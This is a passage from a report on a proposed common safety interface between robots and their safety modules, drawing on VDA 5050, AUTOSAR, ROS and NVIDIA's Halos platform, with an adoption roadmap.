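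A supplier that updates its gate has to make sure that the new version still conforms. If it sends the update straight to customers' robots without the robot maker's knowledge, it may also be substantially modifying those robots and become responsible for them. A common interface should therefore require the robot to reject a new version until the robot's maker, or whoever has taken over as manufacturer, has approved it with a digital signature.

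A robot maker can prepare for modules from other companies by listing the conditions under which they may connect and assessing the resulting combinations in advance. Installing a listed module would then be a change the maker had foreseen. But the number of combinations grows quickly, even without counting software versions, so makers are more likely to approve a short list of tested modules than every module that conforms to the interface.

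These rules determine who has to ensure and document conformity. Separate laws on product liability and contracts determine who pays after an accident.

### The United States

The United States has no general counterpart to CE marking for robots. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, has no robot-specific standard and relies on general rules for machines and on employers' duty to protect workers from recognised hazards. Makers mostly follow voluntary standards, including a national version of ISO 10218 for industrial robots and UL 3300 for service robots. Because no official list favours ISO, an interface from IEEE, ASTM or a consortium could start on nearly equal terms with one from ISO. A supplier would still need the European assessment to sell the same module in Europe.

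## Getting the standard adopted across kinds of robot

Neither EU nor US law requires a robot maker to use a common interface for safety modules. Makers will adopt one only if it saves them money or their customers insist on it.

### Who gains and who pays

Nobody has measured these effects for safety modules, so the table is an estimate.

| Party | Likely gain | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Robot makers | More modules to choose from, more customers | Building and testing the connections, assessing modules they did not design |
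| Model developers | Less safety work for each new robot | Exact action formats, advance notice of updates |
| Module makers | One product for many robots | Easy comparison with rivals |
| Integrators | Faster projects | Less paid work on custom adapters |
| Certifiers | Evidence they can reuse | New test equipment and training |
| Insurers | Comparable logs and failure rates | Claims that involve several suppliers |
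| Buyers | Freedom to replace one supplier | Probably a higher price at first |

A robot maker has to invest in the common interface before it saves anything. Suppose it needs 12 months of an engineer's time to build and test the interface, and then one month to fit each module, while a custom adapter takes four months per module. With two modules, the interface takes 14 months and the adapters take eight. The two approaches take the same time with four modules, and with six the interface saves six months. A maker that adopts the interface while few modules support it loses money, so adoption has to start with somebody who has another motive.

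Large buyers are the most likely to push for the standard. For *AGV & AMR Robotics 2025*, Andersson (2025) interviewed companies that sell and install mobile robots for factories and warehouses. One integrator estimated that four or five of its ten projects involve several robot makers. A software supplier said that large companies' IT departments have no time to connect every new system separately. Andersson adds that the return on software for connecting these systems is hard to prove, partly because some of the savings appear only when the buyer brings in another supplier.

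A company that makes its own robot, model and safety modules has good reasons to avoid a common interface. It can tune the model and the gate together and change the connection between them whenever it likes. A common interface would let customers replace its gate with a cheaper one, and the company would still have to show that its robot stops in time with another company's gate. If it believes that safety belongs inside the model, it will also see little need for an interface.

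Opinion inside large companies varies, though. Two of the 12 people who wrote Kim and colleagues' call for clear interfaces work at Amazon and NVIDIA, although this doesn't commit either employer to that view. BlueBotics, which sells navigation technology and fleet software for mobile robots, takes a middle position. It argues in *VDA 5050 Explained* that robots work together most easily when they all use its technology, but its fleet software also supports the industry's common interface.

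### VDA 5050 and the buyers of mixed fleets

That common interface, VDA 5050, covers the messages between mobile robots and the software that assigns their jobs. The German car industry's association (VDA) and the machine builders' association (VDMA) develop it together. According to Fraunhofer IML's *Saying Goodbye to Communication Problems* (2024), users had long been unhappy that each maker's robots needed that maker's own control system. The car industry felt this most because it runs many robots from different makers.

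Robot makers also stood to gain from VDA 5050. *What is the VDA 5050?*, by IFL, the university institute that leads the technical work, says they can reach more customers and sell their systems alongside other makers' robots. The standard's text is free, and anyone can propose changes on GitHub. Joint tests also let makers find problems before customers did. At one test in April 2024, eight robots from different makers shared a 500 m² course under a single control system.

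Version 3.0 of VDA 5050 came out in March 2026, after seven years of development by VDA's count (VDA, 2026). *VDA 5050 3.0.0 Is Here* (Kuehn, 2026) reports that this version alone took three years and 32 workshops. By November 2025, Andersson considered VDA 5050 the generally accepted standard for connecting mobile robots. He described a rival standard, released in 2021 by the American group MassRobotics, as largely defunct. Manufacturers' own interfaces were still widespread, and some makers connect to VDA 5050 through a translator. MiR, for example, sells an adapter between its robots and other companies' fleet software.

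Mixed fleets still need custom work. BlueBotics reports that the installations its team has seen typically required a lot of extra software to translate between the vehicles' "dialects", and that integrators had to repeat this work for each new vehicle. VDA 5050 also has no common map format, no security model and no rules for recovering from complicated faults. BlueBotics has an interest in pointing out these problems, but Kuehn, whose company helped write version 3.0, also acknowledges that ambiguities in earlier versions led to inconsistent implementations.

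A safety interface would not compete with VDA 5050, which explicitly sets no safety requirements, or with ISO's formal standard for communication between industrial mobile robots, *Robotics — Industrial mobile robots — Communications and interoperability* (2026), which also sets none. Even without safety requirements, the ISO standard took more than three years, from the start of the project in July 2023 to publication in October 2026.

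### AUTOSAR and the rivals who shared a layer

AUTOSAR standardises the layer of software between a car's applications and the chips in its control units. Before AUTOSAR, suppliers adapted this layer to each control unit. When a chip was discontinued shortly before a new car went into production, engineers had to rewrite software under great time pressure. According to AUTOSAR's *20th Anniversary Publication* (2023), people in BMW's electronics division proposed a shared layer in early 2002.

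Their critics feared higher costs, more complexity and the loss of an advantage over competitors. The supporters had to win over BMW's senior managers one at a time, and the board agreed in November 2002. Bosch joined after a single presentation, and other large carmakers and suppliers followed in 2003. They could cooperate because they all had the same problem and customers did not choose cars for the shared layer. They also agreed to share the necessary patents. A maker of safety modules may find such cooperation harder, since the module is its whole product. The standard should therefore cover the messages and let each supplier choose how to detect hazards.

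AUTOSAR's first release appeared in June 2005. Heintzel (2013), in *The Standard*, considers the standard to have matured with the launch of a new BMW 7 Series in October 2008. It took about ten years from its start to gain a significant share of the market. AUTOSAR now has more than 350 partners and reports that almost all microcontroller-based control units in cars use its standard.

By 2023 AUTOSAR maintained nearly 35,000 pages of specifications. A start-up selling one safety monitor could not work through a standard that long. In Stallard's worldwide survey of practitioners, *Comparison of Global Implementations of Autosar*, respondents found the method complicated but still not prescriptive enough, so companies interpreted it differently. AUTOSAR has since asked users about continuing problems getting software tools to work together.

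Working code and tests can settle questions about a standard that more text does not. AUTOSAR released its acceptance tests only in 2014, nine years after its first specifications, and now also writes sample implementations so that companies interpret the text the same way. A safety interface should have acceptance tests and a sample implementation from its first release.

### ROS and the cost of breaking compatibility

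ROS spread without a formal standard. Developers could download it for free, and a sensor maker that supplied a ROS driver could reach everyone who already used the software. Open Robotics' *2025 ROS Metrics Report* counts 984 million package downloads in 2025, 85% more than the year before, and 1,579 companies that use ROS. Downloads are a poor measure of how many robots use ROS, because an automated build can fetch the same packages many times a day.

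The change from ROS 1 to ROS 2, which are not directly compatible, took years. ROS 2 had its first full release in December 2017, but according to Open Robotics' *2022 ROS Metrics Report*, it accounted for just under 40% of downloads in October 2022. By October 2025 its share was 91.2%, mostly because ROS 2 downloads had grown. ROS 1 downloads had fallen by only 5% in a year, to 11.6 million that month. Customers using a safety interface would probably keep old robots running for just as long, and the safety modules in those robots would still need security fixes.

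A module sold as working with ROS 2 may still be incompatible with some robots that use it. ROS 2 can use several middleware products to carry its messages. ROS's *About Different Middleware Vendors* warns that these products are not guaranteed to work with one another and advises users to run the same one throughout a system. A profile for robots with ROS 2 should therefore name the middleware, or a module and a robot that both conform to the profile may be unable to exchange messages.

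### Halos, one company's platform as the norm

The industry could also standardise by default if most robot makers bought the same platform. NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics in June as "a single common safety architecture" for robots. It has three layers:

- The hardware is IGX Thor, a computer with a separate safety processor, and the Holoscan Sensor Bridge, which connects cameras and other sensors.
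- The software, Halos OS, consists of a safety operating system called Halos Core and sample applications. One of these is the camera system that can mute a forklift's own protection.
- An inspection laboratory checks whether customers have built these parts into their products correctly.

A company first asks NVIDIA's experts at the laboratory to inspect its product, and they issue a report and a certificate for the integration of the Halos parts. The company then takes these to an independent certifier, such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, for final certification. The American accreditation board ANAB has accredited the laboratory as an inspection body. NVIDIA counts 43 members, of which 23 work on robots, 16 on automated vehicles and four on both. They include Boston Dynamics, the forklift group KION and several chip makers.

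Agility is the first robot maker to adopt the platform. It is building IGX Thor and Halos Core into its own proprietary system for detecting people near its humanoid Digit, so the platform supplies only part of the safety function. Agility will also have the laboratory inspect Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity.

NVIDIA argues that robot makers can reuse more than 18,000 engineering years of work on vehicle safety. James (2026), in *Nvidia First to Roll Out Full-Stack Safety System for Physical AI*, says Halos appeals to developers because they don't have to assemble a safety case from scratch. This matters most to small companies. Halos also has a head start, because early versions are available now while the common interface doesn't exist. However, when NVIDIA announced the platform, TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting IGX Thor, Halos OS and the sensor bridge for certification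 readiness, so buyers should ask for the finished reports.

Only part of the system that NVIDIA calls open is openly available. The camera application is open source and on GitHub. Registered developers can get early access to Halos Core and to detailed documentation of the architecture. NVIDIA provides the note on how to use IGX and Halos OS in a safety context only under a non-disclosure agreement. An outside researcher who wants to check the safety argument, or a competitor who wants to build a compatible part, would have to sign that agreement first.

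Dependence on one supplier is a reasonable worry for three reasons. A robot maker that has certified its safety functions on IGX Thor would have to repeat much of that work to change chips, so NVIDIA could raise prices or drop a product without losing many customers. One flaw in Halos Core could affect robots from many makers at once. NVIDIA also owns the laboratory that inspects its parts. The accreditation and the independent final certificate reduce this last concern, provided the certifier examines the evidence rather than just accepting the laboratory's report.

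NVIDIA also helps write the standards. It says it convenes the groups responsible for IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, and ISO/IEC TS 22440, the coming specification on AI and functional safety. It also leads a related IEC group and contributes to the draft standard for balancing robots. Committees need people with this experience, and a convenor steers the discussion but cannot approve a standard alone. Other companies should still send their own experts, because otherwise the requirements may come to fit NVIDIA's platform.

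Halos and an open interface can coexist, because an action gate on IGX Thor could exchange the same messages as a gate on any other chip. Buyers can test for lock-in by replacing the Halos gate with another company's and checking whether the rest of the robot's software runs unchanged.

### A small core, tried on four machines

The precedents suggest that the standard should have a short mandatory part and separate profiles. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) is a useful example. It makes five of its eight message channels mandatory, including those for orders, the robot's state and a factsheet about the robot. The other three, including the one for traffic zones, are optional.

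A safety interface could also manage with five mandatory messages:

1. a description of the module or robot, with its versions and safe states
2. a heartbeat that includes whether the sender is inside its operating conditions
3. a risk report
4. a command
5. a reply that accepts the command or gives the reason why the robot can't comply

Every message would also carry its timestamps, sequence number and sender. Plans, explanations and a model's internal features would be optional. Each profile would set the values for one kind of robot, such as its deadlines and hazard codes.

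The table shows this core applied to four machines, with invented values. The drone flies 30 m above the ground, and the car drives at 100 km/h.

| | Warehouse arm | Humanoid | Delivery drone | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 m/s | 1 m/s | 15 m/s | 28 m/s |
| Temporary state | None needed | Standing, balancing | Hovering, after 3 s | Stopped in its lane, after 6 s |
| Final safe state | Still, holding its load, after 0.5 s | Kneeling, power off, after 3 s | Landed, after 15 s | Parked off the road, after 30 s |
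| Space it needs | Its fenced or monitored area | 0.8 m of clear floor | A clear landing place | A free hard shoulder |
| Positions relative to | The arm's base | A map of the building | The earth, with height | A road map with lanes |
| Approaching | A person at 1.6 m/s | A person at 1.6 m/s | Another drone at 15 m/s | Another car at 28 m/s |
| Gap closed in 0.1 s | 0.26 m | 0.26 m | 3 m | 5.6 m |

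The same stop command works on all four because it triggers a declared safe state. If the core defined "stop" as cutting the power, the drone would fall for about 2.5 s and hit the ground at about 24 m/s, ignoring air resistance. The reply can also stay the same, so a monitor doesn't need rules about kneeling or landing.

The design's keep-out circle on the floor is enough for the humanoid, but the drone could fly over it or descend into it. The core therefore has to describe regions in three dimensions from the start, and the profiles for ground robots can set the height to unlimited. Robots also have to respond differently when a monitor's heartbeat fails. An arm can stop, but a drone that landed immediately might come down on a busy road.

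Cars fit a shared standard least well. Carmakers already have AUTOSAR, their own functional safety standard and an agreed list of assumptions about other road users, and separate laws cover cars and aircraft. A full car profile would duplicate much of this. It makes more sense to start with arms, mobile robots and humanoids, leave room for drones, and share with carmakers only the definitions useful to both, such as how to express the age and expiry of data.

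### Standardising while the models still change

Critics can fairly object that VLAs are changing too fast for a standard. If a committee had standardized an interface for robots with a separate planner, a robot with a VLA might have had no separate plan to send. A standard written around today's action chunks could be just as outdated in three years.

This is a good argument against standardising the inside of the autonomy stack, but a much weaker one against standardising the connection just before the motors, since any future model will also have to move joints or wheels. The connection for plans should stay optional until developers agree on what a plan contains. Waiting also has a drawback, because every robot maker that builds its safety case on a private platform will find it more expensive to switch later.

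Users can tell from a version number how much an update will disrupt them. VDA changes the first number when an update breaks compatibility, for example by adding a mandatory field. It changes the second for new features, such as an optional field, and the third for small corrections.

Optional fields need an extra rule in a safety interface, because an older gate ignores fields it doesn't recognise. Suppose version 1.0 has a command that keeps the robot below 0.4 m/s, and version 1.1 adds an optional field that applies the limit only to the left arm. An older gate slows the whole robot, which is inconvenient but usually safe. If version 1.1 added an optional keep-out region, an older gate would still limit the speed but could let the robot enter the region. An optional field should therefore only explain or relax a restriction. Anything that adds or tightens a restriction needs a new message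 type, which an older gate visibly rejects.

Even a field that relaxes a restriction can matter for safety. If the field permits the robot to move a hot pan away from somebody's arm, an older gate that doesn't support it would keep the pan where it is. Each gate's description has to list the fields the gate supports, and a module must check that list before it relies on a field.

Trial use limits the damage from early mistakes. ISO can publish a provisional document called a Publicly Available Specification, which it has to convert into another kind of document or withdraw within six years. When a new design needs different messages, the old version can continue beside it. AUTOSAR did this from 2015, when it began a second platform for connected and automated cars and kept its original one for conventional control units. The drawback is that suppliers have to maintain both.

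### A path in five stages

Each stage below ends with a test, so that the project doesn't move on merely because a date has passed. The numbers are proposals.

| Stage | Work | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One connection | Two robot makers and two gate makers connect commands to action gates, with free text, code and tests | All four combinations pass the same tests with changes only to configuration files |
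| 2. Shared meaning | Three monitor makers join, and all meet for public tests | In the same recorded scenes, each gate responds within agreed limits whichever monitor is connected |
| 3. Trial use | Robots work for a year at sites closed to the public, with one profile | One site replaces a module and another updates its VLA without custom code, and the logs explain every safety stop |
| 4. A second kind of robot | The group writes a humanoid profile and submits the frozen text to ISO | The humanoid passes without any change to the mandatory core |
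| 5. Purchasing | Buyers and machine-specific standards refer to the interface | At least three unrelated module makers and two independent laboratories support it |

The second stage is the most likely to fail, because it tests whether makers mean the same thing by their messages. Joint tests of mobile robots reached the equivalent of the first stage, yet integrators still had to write software for each vehicle's dialect. If the monitors can't pass, the group should publish only the connection to the action gate, which would be useful by itself, and keep risk reports experimental.

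The last test protects buyers from replacing one dependence with another. If a hospital requires the interface when only one company sells gates that conform to it, that company can set the price.

Someone also has to pay for the first two stages, before the interface saves anyone money. A few warehouse operators or carmakers that buy robots from several suppliers could fund the shared tests and promise to prefer conforming products in their next orders. They should include a gate built on NVIDIA's Halos platform among the first four products, so that if Halos becomes common anyway, its customers can still connect other companies' modules.

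Adoption will probably be slow. If the interface took as long as AUTOSAR, a project that started in 2027 would reach significant market penetration around 2037. Making the text free and testing early might shorten this, but version 3.0 of VDA 5050 took three years, which suggests that competitors need time to agree even when the documents are open.
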